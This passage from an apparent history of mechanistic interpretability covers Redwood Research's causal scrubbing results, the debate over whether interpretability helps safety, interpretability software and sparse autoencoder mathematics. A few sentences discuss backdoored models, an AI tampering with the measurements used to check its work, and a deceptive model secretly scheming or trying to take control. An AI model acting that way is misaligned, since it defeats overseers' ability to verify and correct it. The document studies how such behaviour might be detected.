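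The existing tools therefore worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, although the team had first written some of the software for small models and then largely redesigned it for big ones. The finding that a few components directly produce most of a behaviour also held, at least for this task. But the team had chosen six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well, and had concentrated on the last stage of the computation.

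The "correct letter" heads had the clearest function. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the letter of the correct answer and raise its score. Other heads, which the team called content gatherers, first bring information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The "correct letter" heads differ from induction heads, which would attend to the answer's text, where an earlier head had left a copy of the letter.

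The team then tried to work out what information the correct letter heads use to find the letter. The heads' queries and keys have 128 numbers each, but three dimensions were enough to choose between the letters without any loss of performance. The team changed the prompts to test whether these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". Different punctuation between the answers made no difference, as expected. When random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

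The heads use something like an item's place in a list, but also rely partly on something specific to the letters A to D. The team wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, and warned that its variable names were only approximately correct. Other results remained unexplained. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched individually. Later parts of the model may have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, but the team didn't establish this.

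Lieberum and colleagues concluded that researchers had become much better at finding where information flows than at working out what it is. Faster methods did not help with the second task, because edge attribution patching and ACDC return only a list of connections. Patching can test a guess about what a component represents, but the researcher must first think of the property and then write prompts that vary only that property. This was feasible for names and answer letters. An attention head or MLP layer may also represent many things at once, and patching the whole component changes them all. Later researchers applied the same gradient estimates to edges between learned features, which are each meant to represent one thing.

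## Groups that left mechanistic interpretability, 2022–2025

Redwood Research found the IOI circuit and developed causal scrubbing, but it stopped doing mechanistic interpretability within a few months of publishing its causal scrubbing results. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who led much of this work, discuss the decision in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation from about 2025. They are frank about their mistakes, but they are recalling events from years earlier, and Shlegeris thinks they dwell on failures more readily than most researchers. Some of the results behind the decision are public, so their memories are not the only evidence.

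### The scrubbing scores

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers chose tokens after which copying from earlier text tends to help. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed the model's two induction heads an unrelated text. They scored each explanation by the share of this 0.053 difference that it recovered.

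In the standard explanation, queries come only from the current token, keys from the previous-token head and values from the token being copied. The team tested these claims separately and then together, and revised the explanation four times:

| Version of the explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
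| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs four first-layer heads exactly as in the original model | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead assumes that three of those heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard explanation recovers about a third of what the heads contribute. The last version does much better. The team preferred it to the one that scored 91%, because that one runs a head exactly as in the original model, which explains nothing about the head. The last version is more complicated than the standard two-step mechanism, since the induction heads also use information from several other heads and from earlier tokens.

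In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. If longer explanations behaved the same way, a 20-step explanation whose steps each scored 97% would score only 54% overall. Five rows from one tiny model can't establish a general rule, but they suggest why a circuit can score well at every step and still do badly as a whole.

Redwood also used causal scrubbing to test its explanation of a three-layer transformer that judges whether the brackets in a string are balanced. The broad claims about which heads perform which check recovered 88–93% of the loss. A more detailed version recovered 72%, but this was measured from a very high starting loss of 4.30. Its loss was still 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from ignoring the string and always giving the average odds. The detailed version did capture some of the model's behavior, since it classified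 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, applied causal scrubbing to its circuit while at Redwood. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the paper's own test, and a version that made more specific claims about the heads' inputs kept 22%. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, but with 100 prompts the averages are probably accurate to within about 13 points. Part of the drop occurred because causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces activations with those from other sentences instead of averages, and it checks individual paths between heads as well as the heads themselves. Variengien came to think the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper.

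Nobody at Redwood was sure what counted as a good score for an explanation. In a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, a co-author admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were low enough that the explanations were only partly right, and it was unclear whether partly right explanations would help make AI safe. The co-author proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

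In January 2024, Shlegeris reviewed the work more harshly on the same page. He wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these had led Redwood to abandon the field. He believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of what goes on in a model larger than a toy.

### How a small model chooses "is" or "was"

Greenblatt had meanwhile reached a similar view through research that Redwood mostly never published. He studied how language models with two to four layers predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. This choice accounts for a fairly large part of a model's loss, and almost anything in the preceding text may affect it. The IOI team had written sentences in which a clear rule determined the right answer, but nobody had reason to expect that the choice between "is" and "was" would be easy to explain.

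His method was to rewrite the model as a sum of terms of increasing complexity. In outline, if $s$ is the score for "is" minus the score for "was", and $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

$$s=\sum_i f(t_i)+\sum_{i,j}g(t_i,t_j)+\sum_{i,j,k}q(t_i,t_j,t_k)+\dots$$

The first sum treats each token separately, the second adjusts for pairs of tokens, and so on. Greenblatt then read a lot of web text to work out what each kind of term did and which terms he could simplify or remove.

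He found a huge number of small heuristics. Individual words pushed the prediction one way or the other, capitalization changed how much the model attended to them, and terms for pairs and triples of words corrected the totals. Some of the remaining calculation took place in MLP layers and followed no pattern he could describe. He saw no way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another machine-learning model.

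The calculations also became unmanageable. A text of 100 tokens contains 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five, and the team spent a lot of time writing code to handle the higher-order terms. Greenblatt got further with specially designed "polynomial" models, whose structure made them easier to break into parts.

He concluded more generally that when a circuit experiment shows that a model uses mechanism Y to compute X, readers may take Y to be *the* explanation of X, even though it may be one of many mechanisms and not the most important. This mistake is especially likely when researchers choose behaviours that look easy and then highlight the parts they understand. He recommended asking what share of the effect the mechanism accounts for.

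Nobody outside Redwood can check the study, and Greenblatt no longer remembers all the details. He said he had spent too long on infrastructure and had done "so many things that were kind of dumb". A better decomposition might have revealed a simpler pattern, and he doubts that the one he used matched how the models work. He thinks larger models are mostly no easier to understand, but he didn't repeat the study on one.

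Shlegeris offered a reason to expect transformers to be messy inside. In biology, a protein is a useful unit because its parts are physically attached and so interact far more with one another than with anything else. Transformers have no such clumps, and he suspects that any description above the level of the basic arithmetic will lose a lot of information. The scrubbing results are compatible with this conjecture but don't establish it, since the broad account of the bracket classifier did quite well.

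### The reassessment of December 2022

In December 2022 Redwood was running REMIX, a bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris questioned whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he became increasingly sceptical. Greenblatt had been pessimistic even before the bootcamp. He felt that the literature had led him to expect a much deeper understanding of models than researchers had, though he allowed that Redwood might not have read the papers carefully enough. Other specialists seem to have been less surprised. When Redwood asked some contributors to the original induction-head paper to guess how the standard explanation would score, their guesses were about right.

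The two also looked for safety problems that nobody could solve without access to a model's internals. For most of the problems they considered, the sensible first project didn't require an explanation that a person could understand.

In the first half of 2023, Redwood therefore studied problems where examining a model's internals might still work better than watching its behaviour. One was detecting, while a model is running, backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave). The team began with elaborate methods based partly on causal scrubbing, then found that simpler methods did better. Simple methods also did better on a benchmark for detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. The test problems were strange and abstract, a choice Shlegeris regrets, so the results don't prove that simple methods would win everywhere. Redwood then moved to other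 safety work.

In the podcast, Greenblatt suggests that "not do interpretability" would have been a reasonable policy for Redwood from the start, and Shlegeris agrees. They wish they had spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan would need. This judgement is only about Redwood's priorities, and Shlegeris says that interpretability may be "still good for another reason" and that he now believes it is. He thinks that if Redwood had stayed in the field, its researchers should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting it, without demanding that every project lead to a safety application.

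Both are still interested in models' internals. Greenblatt wants to know how a language model makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, and thinks researchers could study this without explaining individual neurons, just as people can learn how crows make decisions without understanding crow neurons.

### Conjecture and Apollo Research

Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, gave different reasons for doubt. In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023), he argued that an advanced AI will learn as it goes and do much of its thinking through tools and other parts of its environment, so a complete account of the network would leave out much of the system. He also expected most interpretability research to make AI more capable without making it easier to control, because companies have little incentive to accept monitoring. Neither argument depends on how good the explanations are,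 so better scrubbing scores wouldn't answer them.

Leahy still called the work of Olah's team brilliant, but said it was at a very early stage. He did not announce an end to Conjecture's own interpretability research, so his post is evidence of lost confidence, but not evidence that Conjecture left the field. Lee Sharkey later moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, and continued his interpretability work there.

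Apollo was still in the field in January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues published their survey of open problems. Six of the survey's authors gave Apollo as their affiliation. Some people who had worked on Redwood Research's projects also remained in the field after Redwood left it. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of the six Apollo authors, had worked on Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing*. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the survey, had worked on the IOI study and was by then at Google DeepMind.

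### Incomplete explanations and safety uses

Greenblatt and Shlegeris set out their objections in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion with Neel Nanda, who had stayed in the field.

Greenblatt thought an explanation of a language model had to recover around 99% of the model's performance, measured as improvement over a baseline that predicts each word from word frequencies. Most of that improvement comes from basic things like grammar, which much weaker models also learn. Greenblatt roughly estimated that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that recovered less than 98% of its performance would leave something no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that posed no danger.

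Nanda found this argument compelling, but he didn't accept the threshold. He thought GPT-4's important advantages over GPT-3.5 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets things right, so a researcher might explain some of those without explaining everything. He also pointed out that the test itself may cause some of the missing performance, because replacing one component's output can disturb others that have learned to work with it, even if the explanation of that component is correct.

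Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed a test that would avoid counting basic grammar. Researchers would choose a task that a large model can do and a small one can't, find an explanation of how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If this closed 80% of the performance gap between the models, the explanation would have to contain something the small model lacked. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic about it either.

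The objection about safety would remain even with much better explanations. An incomplete explanation can't rule out that a model is secretly scheming against researchers, because the scheming could be in the part they haven't explained. Greenblatt argued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that even translating a model completely into a huge program with understandable variables might not settle the matter, because the parts could interact in unexpected ways. He thought it would be easier to use interpretability to expose a deceptive model than to clear an honest one, for example by finding inputs on which the model tries to take control.

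Other methods can also be used to look for deception. Someone who suspects it could question the model, or train a probe to recognise deception from the model's activations. Greenblatt was willing to fund interpretability before it could compete with such methods, provided that researchers eventually made the comparison. He called the field a reasonable bet for some resources. His complaint is partly about cost, and it could be right even if every published circuit were accurate.

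### Whether sparse autoencoders change the case

Redwood's critics can fairly reply that it left mechanistic interpretability too early. Shlegeris had his doubts in the classroom in the same month that Sharkey's team at Conjecture reported inconclusive results from sparse autoencoders on a language model, and the method produced working results only later. If explanations were poor because researchers were using the wrong units of analysis, better units might have improved them.

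This explanation doesn't fit the induction-head result very well. The model in Redwood's test had no MLP layers, so polysemantic neurons can't account for the missing 65%, and the team recovered most of it by including more heads and more tokens. Attention heads might have a superposition problem of their own, as Nanda suggested. The explanation is more plausible for the "is" or "was" study, since some of the models Greenblatt examined did have MLP layers.

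The first successes did not bring Redwood's researchers back either. By December 2023, Anthropic had reported interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model. Greenblatt said that results like these had made him more optimistic, but that current work was still far from useful. Even Nanda said he would be surprised if a sparse autoencoder reached the precision Greenblatt was asking for. Rohin Shah, commenting on the discussion by Greenblatt and colleagues, agreed that researchers weren't recovering 99% of the loss with reasonably sparse explanations, even for parts of a model's behaviour.

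Lucius Bushnaq, another of the Apollo researchers on the 2025 survey, questioned whether models compute with the features that sparse autoencoders find. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find "giraffe" and "elephant" features, because each animal appears in few of the requests. These features would be easy to interpret, even though the model draws using only the fifty properties.

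Sam Marks and two colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, Pythia-70m, and on a version of it with random weights. If the features merely reflected patterns in the text, the random network should have produced good ones too. Most of its features showed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. Training the language model therefore does contribute something to the features. But the trained network's features could still be convenient summaries, as in Bushnaq's example, and Marks agreed that the criticism was valid.

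*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* explains why one researcher left after about six months in the field, spent partly on circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. The researcher had looked for the circuit that makes the language model Gemma-2b refuse requests, but found little of interest. The main lesson was that existing sparse autoencoders might not reveal anything useful about circuits. The researcher also blamed a lack of mentoring and a dislike of this kind of work, and found the timing frustrating because practical successes were starting to appear. One person's six months are weak evidence about a method, but they show that not everyone who left did so because they hadn't tried it.

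On the podcast, Greenblatt also discussed auditing games, in which researchers try to discover what is wrong with a deliberately altered model. Teams at Anthropic had succeeded in these games partly by noticing which features were active. Greenblatt said this took only a shallow understanding of the model, and that weak tools built quickly would probably have worked as well. A direct comparison could prove this guess wrong.

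By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that several breakthroughs in this period had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success. Nanda's view of the original ambition was closer to Redwood's. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, though he still ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team and saw the field as one useful tool among many. Redwood's evidence came from old methods because it left the field early, but later methods had not met its standard of completeness either.

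### What the leavers kept

Greenblatt and Shlegeris came to strongly prefer trying the simplest method first. Shlegeris says they insist on baselines because of mistakes Redwood had made earlier, and the backdoor project shows why they needed this rule.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt still ask what share of a behaviour an explanation covers, but Shlegeris no longer wants researchers to use that number as the final test. He thinks faithful explanations are out of reach, so he would judge work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task. Greenblatt still uses the share explained to guard against exaggerated claims.

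Some of this was already present among the people who stayed. In the 2023 discussion, Nanda's favourite example was his students' study of a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words the model would otherwise repeat. The students found that their explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and that a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Nanda thought this was the best explanation of any model component on its full range of inputs. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation. Both sides agreed on what to measure, but that doesn't show that Nanda's students learned to measure it from Redwood.

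Causal scrubbing had a clearer influence. One of the researchers behind ACDC, an automated circuit-finding method, wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that it had inspired their work. Shlegeris thought Redwood's negative results had changed few minds. If he was right, other researchers adopted part of the method more readily than they accepted the conclusion its inventors drew from it.

The researcher who left after working on sparse autoencoders was unsure how many skills would transfer. They had learned from mechanistic interpretability to guard against self-deception, improvise, and produce a first graph quickly, but had learned little about training or evaluating language models or writing code for large experiments.

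## The software, from Lucid to circuit-tracer, 2018–2026

In 2018, Olah and his colleagues released Lucid, a feature visualisation library written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. OpenAI Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron, later published such visualisations. Olah's new team at Anthropic had little use for Lucid's code when it turned to language models, because Lucid was made for image networks and the team's new tools ran on PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow.

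The history of the language-model tools is easier to follow because their developers often wrote down what they borrowed. Almost all of these tools rely on hooks.

### Hooks

A language model normally returns only its scores for the next token and discards the activations it computed along the way. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a named point in the network. When the calculation reaches that point, the program passes the activation to the function, which can save a copy or return a different activation for the rest of the network to use.

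The pseudocode below patches one attention head in GPT-2 small. It follows the syntax of TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use for this.

```
clean   = "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to"
altered = "When Ruth and Sam went to the shop, Kate gave the bag to"
```

scores, saved = model.run_with_cache(altered)

def swap_head(activation, hook):
    activation[:, :, 9] = saved[hook.name][:, :, 9]
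    return activation

normal  = model(clean)
patched = model.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", swap_head)])

effect = logit_difference(patched) - logit_difference(normal)
```

The function `swap_head` replaces the activations of head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, with those saved from the altered prompt. Layers and heads are numbered from zero. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens because the function copies activations position by position.

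### Garcon and PySvelte

PyTorch's own hooks work well in a notebook as long as the model fits on one machine. Anthropic's largest models did not fit, so Nelson Elhage built Garcon. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in an article released with their paper on transformer circuits.

Garcon keeps the model on a server and lets the researcher work from a notebook. The server runs one process for each GPU. One process receives each request and passes it to the others, and they all carry it out at the same time. Garcon then collects the results from whichever GPUs have them, so the researcher only has to know the name of a point in the model, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`.

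The hook functions also run on the server, so much less data has to travel. For example, to find the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly, the team might run millions of texts through a model. A hook at each layer can keep a running top ten for each neuron and send back only the final lists. Elhage and colleagues estimated that returning all the activations would make this kind of job orders of magnitude slower.

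Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's other systems, and the company published its design rather than the program. Its convention for hook functions came from PyTorch. The team built Garcon to work with large models, then used it for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook. The software therefore moved roughly from large models to small ones.

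PySvelte, Olah's library for diagrams, lets researchers call interactive web graphics from Python. Its main example is a viewer for attention patterns, and the 2021 paper uses a variant of it. Anthropic's *PySvelte* repository has been read-only since 23 December 2021, the day after the paper's release, and carries a warning that the library is "totally unsupported". The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* draws its diagrams with a different library, CircuitsVis. Both libraries have a test graphic named `Hello` that displays a greeting in the same way, which suggests that CircuitsVis's developers knew PySvelte's design.

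### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda lost access to Garcon when he left Anthropic to do independent research. He found good public tools for training and running models but very few for studying their internals, so in 2022 he wrote his own library, TransformerLens. In its documentation, he describes the core features as "heavily inspired" by Garcon's interface and credits Elhage and Olah. Garcon's code belonged to Anthropic, so Nanda rewrote a design he already knew.

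Nanda left out the server because he wanted people outside the big companies to be able to study small models in a free online notebook, where the model can run in the notebook itself.

He also gave the library its own transformer, HookedTransformer, and the library loaded the weights of other people's models into it. Every model then had the same named points, so code written for one usually worked on another. By default, the library also adjusted the weights in ways that simplify analysis without changing the model's predictions. For instance, it folded part of the rescaling before each layer into the neighbouring weights, a simplification that Elhage and colleagues had used in their mathematical study of two-layer models.

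Researchers used TransformerLens for much of the public work on small models, including ACDC and Connor Kissane's partial replication of the induction-head phase change. The ARENA training course uses TransformerLens to teach induction heads and the IOI circuit.

### Tools for learned features

TransformerLens once included code for running a model with sparse autoencoders inserted. Version 2.0 removed this code, and the functions moved to SAELens, a separate library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. A copy of an older TransformerLens guide on ecosyste.ms describes SAELens as "built on top of TransformerLens".

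Circuit-tracer is an open-source library that produces attribution graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced it in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring what models represent.

Hanna and Piotrowski built much of *circuit-tracer* from existing parts. According to its PyPI page, the default version inherits from HookedTransformer, so it reuses Nanda's code and adds to it. The browser viewer is the one from Anthropic's papers. For the language model Gemma 2, the library uses transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and published.

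The public tool for attribution graphs therefore reuses code from TransformerLens, a library for small models. This reuse did not extend to work on a production model, because Anthropic had already traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own software. Other groups also wrote their own programs for the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a separate library from EleutherAI and an internal one at Goodfire in an August 2025 joint post by researchers from five organisations. TransformerLens probably saved the Fellows time, but someone would have built a public tool without it.

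A different group created nnsight, which solves the same problem as Garcon for people outside the AI companies. It wraps an existing PyTorch model instead of rewriting it. Through NDIF, a service that hosts large open models, researchers can read and change activations in models too large for their own computers. nnsight's designers started from the way machine-learning libraries record a calculation as a graph of operations. They turned the researcher's changes into such a graph, which is sent to the server. If they arrived at a remote server and named access points without copying Garcon, the idea may not have depended on Anthropic's early work.

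### What breaks with size

A tool like Garcon can hide the inconvenience of splitting a model over several GPUs. Training a dictionary of features adds the problems of storing the activations and the dictionary itself.

The joint post has a section on both by five researchers, one of them Piotrowski. It reports on their work with open models and is not an account of how Anthropic trains its internal dictionaries. By their figures, collecting activations for a billion tokens from every layer of Llama-1B takes more than 130 terabytes. This model has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. A transcoder needs the input and the output of each MLP layer, so at two bytes per number one token takes

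$$16\times 2{,}048\times 2\times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

and a billion tokens take about 131 terabytes. That's for a very small model by current standards.

Stored tokens are usually shuffled before training, because neighbouring tokens from one text have similar activations and unshuffled batches would lack variety. Few groups can store and shuffle the whole dataset, so the post recommends a buffer of at least a million tokens, which the program fills, draws from at random, and refills when it runs low. For Llama-1B, a million tokens take up about 131 gigabytes. The five researchers also tried training without any shuffling. Training became less stable, but the final transcoders were hardly worse, so some of this engineering may be unnecessary.

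Dictionaries grow fastest in cross-layer transcoders, where each feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones. A feature needs a separate vector for every layer it writes to. With $n$ layers and $F$ features in each, the number of these output vectors is

$$F\,(n + (n-1) + \dots + 1) = F\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A transcoder that writes only to its own layer needs $Fn$ decoder vectors for $n$ layers with $F$ features each. In a 16-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder, which also writes to every later layer, needs 136 vectors for every 16 of these, or 8.5 times as many.

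One of the dictionaries available for Llama 3.2 1B has 32,768 features per layer, about 524,000 in all. Its output vectors hold 9.1 billion numbers and its input vectors another 1.1 billion, so the dictionary is about eight times the size of the model it describes. Training also needs memory for Adam, the standard method for updating weights, which keeps two running averages per weight. The five researchers found that the weights could use two bytes each, but that reliable training required four bytes for each average. One-byte averages worked in some cases. At ten bytes per weight, training this dictionary takes about 102 gigabytes before the program has processed any text, more than many GPUs can hold.

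The standard remedy is to shard the features across GPUs. Each GPU calculates what its own features contribute to the rebuilt activations, and the GPUs then add up their results. For every token, they must exchange up to 32,768 numbers, one for each dimension of each layer. This is slow once a dictionary needs more than the eight GPUs of a typical machine, because connections between machines are slower than those inside one.

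The other method is to split each output vector so that each GPU rebuilds only some of the dimensions. Because the dictionary is sparse, the GPUs then need to exchange only which features are active and how strongly, which takes 600 numbers for a token with 300 active features. Sparsity also saves arithmetic, since a program can skip the features that are at zero. Groups borrowed freely from one another's methods for doing this. Google DeepMind's version slightly modifies one that OpenAI developed for its sparse autoencoders.

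Using a finished dictionary is much easier than training one. The circuit-tracer library can handle Gemma 2 2B on a free online notebook with 15 gigabytes of GPU memory, because it can load feature vectors only when needed and move parts of the model to ordinary memory or disk.

### A page for every unit

The software has changed more than what researchers use it to look at. A neuron's page on OpenAI Microscope showed what activated the neuron most, and the circuits articles also showed which other neurons it was connected to.

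With text, researchers had to rely on top-activating examples, which Garcon collected for MLP neurons by keeping a running top ten. Anthropic made pages of such examples for sparse-autoencoder features, and Callum McDougall then wrote a public reproduction of those pages. Neuronpedia's first feature pages came from McDougall's code, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

A Neuronpedia page shows passages with the activating words highlighted, the next tokens the feature makes most and least likely, and a short label written by a language model. The site's developers conceded at launch that these labels were "not currently amazing". In the attribution-graph viewer, clicking a feature opens a page of the same kind, and another panel lists the features connected to it. Users can also group several features and name the group.

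The lists of connections in the attribution graph viewer look like the old lists of weights, but they explain the answer to a single prompt and may not hold for the next.

Developers have since extended the page to other units. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe graphs with attention features from a group called OpenMOSS. For each attention feature, the connections panel lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another, which the QK circuit was meant to explain. They also present a viewer for a small OpenAI model that writes Python code and has mostly zero weights. The model's neurons carry meaning when they are negative as well as positive, so the page shows both extremes side by side. For example, one neuron is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function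 `sorted`.

The lineage is well documented from Anthropic's feature pages onward, because people copied code or said what they were reproducing. The evidence for the earlier link, from Microscope to Anthropic, is mostly that Olah was involved in both. Showing what activates a unit most is a fairly obvious idea, and others could have had it. Its main weakness, that the strongest examples can make a unit look more specific than it is, also carried over, though the SoLU team had already run into it.

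### The public tools in late 2026

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, abandoned the single transformer implementation that earlier versions used for all models. It instead wraps the version of each model that Hugging Face distributes. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that every new type of model had to be rewritten to fit the old implementation, HookedTransformer, and that any difference from the original could introduce errors. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 types of model, compared with about two dozen families in version 2.0.

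The new version also leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old adjustments, so rerunning an old analysis without them may produce different activations from the same model. The old version could load a model across several GPUs, but the TransformerLens migration guide still treats this as an open problem in the new one. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, has been the main maintainer since February 2026, and releases have continued. Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server* page describes a tool that installs version 3.6.0.

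Larson plans to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, but circuit-tracer's default mode depends on it. The alternative mode uses nnsight and works with most Hugging Face models, but it is slower, needs more memory and is still experimental. Circuit-tracer has expanded well beyond its first two models and now supports Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Version 0.5.0 is on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, though a contributor uploaded it from a personal copy of the code rather than from Decode's own.

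SAELens reached version 6 in July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page, and David Chanin still develops it. In April 2026 he added a benchmark of about 16,000 artificial features to test whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them. Sharkey's team had used the same kind of test in 2022, on a much smaller scale.

Neuronpedia has been open source since March 2025, when Lin (2025) also released four terabytes of data (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). In January 2026 the site was running several models on nnsight, including Llama 3.3 70B (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). By the end of August it had replaced nnsight with a new program, interp-engine, for its own production work. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, has posts up to October 2026.

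Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, says his team built interp-engine from scratch. It runs on vLLM, software for serving language models to many users quickly, and adds 34 standard points where a researcher can read or change activations. Lin reports that his team measured over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a demonstration on the same model was only about seven times faster. The team also compared its outputs for more than 50 models with other tools' outputs and found errors in some of those tools.

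The team wrote interp-engine with the help of AI, and Larson is working on a tool that has Claude write the code for connecting new models to TransformerLens. Rewriting a library used to take months of a skilled person's time, so later groups had a strong reason to build on earlier code. As rewriting takes less time, shared code will become a weaker guide to which earlier research a project depended on. For example, interp-engine has kept hooks but dropped the programs that Neuronpedia previously used to provide them.

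## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to production models, 2023–2024

At the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey's team at Conjecture had a sparse autoencoder that recovered features planted in synthetic data but gave inconclusive results on a small language model. Within a year, two groups had the method working on small models. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic had trained autoencoders with millions of features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had done the same on GPT-4. Small-model research had motivated the method, but getting it to work on production models was mostly engineering.

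### The method

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model and calculates one number for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from these numbers:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i .$$

Here $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and the bias $b_i$ sets how well $x$ must match before the feature becomes active. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

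$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\| .$$

This is the reconstruction error plus L1 penalty that Sharkey's team had used, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, also includes the length $\|d_i\|$ in the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction very long.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_3=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so $x=(2,\,0)$. If the encoder's weights equal the directions, the three scores before any bias are 2, 1.2 and −1.2. Feature 2 gets a positive score only because its direction overlaps with feature 1's. Anthropic's toy model had shown this interference.

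With no biases, the autoencoder activates features 1 and 2 and reconstructs $x$ as $(2.72,\,0.96)$. A bias of −1.2 on every feature reduces feature 2 to zero, so only the correct feature is active, but it also reduces feature 1 from 2 to 0.8, which is much too weak. The squared error is 1.44 in both cases. With $\lambda=0.5$, the biases lower the total loss from 3.04 to 1.84.

A trained encoder can choose other weights and do better than this. But the L1 penalty would weaken the feature even if the encoder could set $f_1$ to any value it liked, because

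$$(2-f_1)^2+0.5f_1$$

is lowest at $f_1=1.75$, not at 2. Researchers call this fault shrinkage.

### TopK and JumpReLU

The two best-known later versions both address shrinkage. The GPT-4 paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed such autoencoders in 2013. TopK needs no L1 penalty, and researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it.

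JumpReLU, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's score. An ordinary ReLU can suppress a weak score only by subtracting the same amount from strong ones, whereas JumpReLU leaves a score alone once it passes the threshold. The penalty is on the number of active features, not on their total strength. This number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, which means that training has to rely on a smoothed estimate.

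| Rule | Active features in the example | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 2, 1.2, 0 | (2.72, 0.96) | 1.44 |
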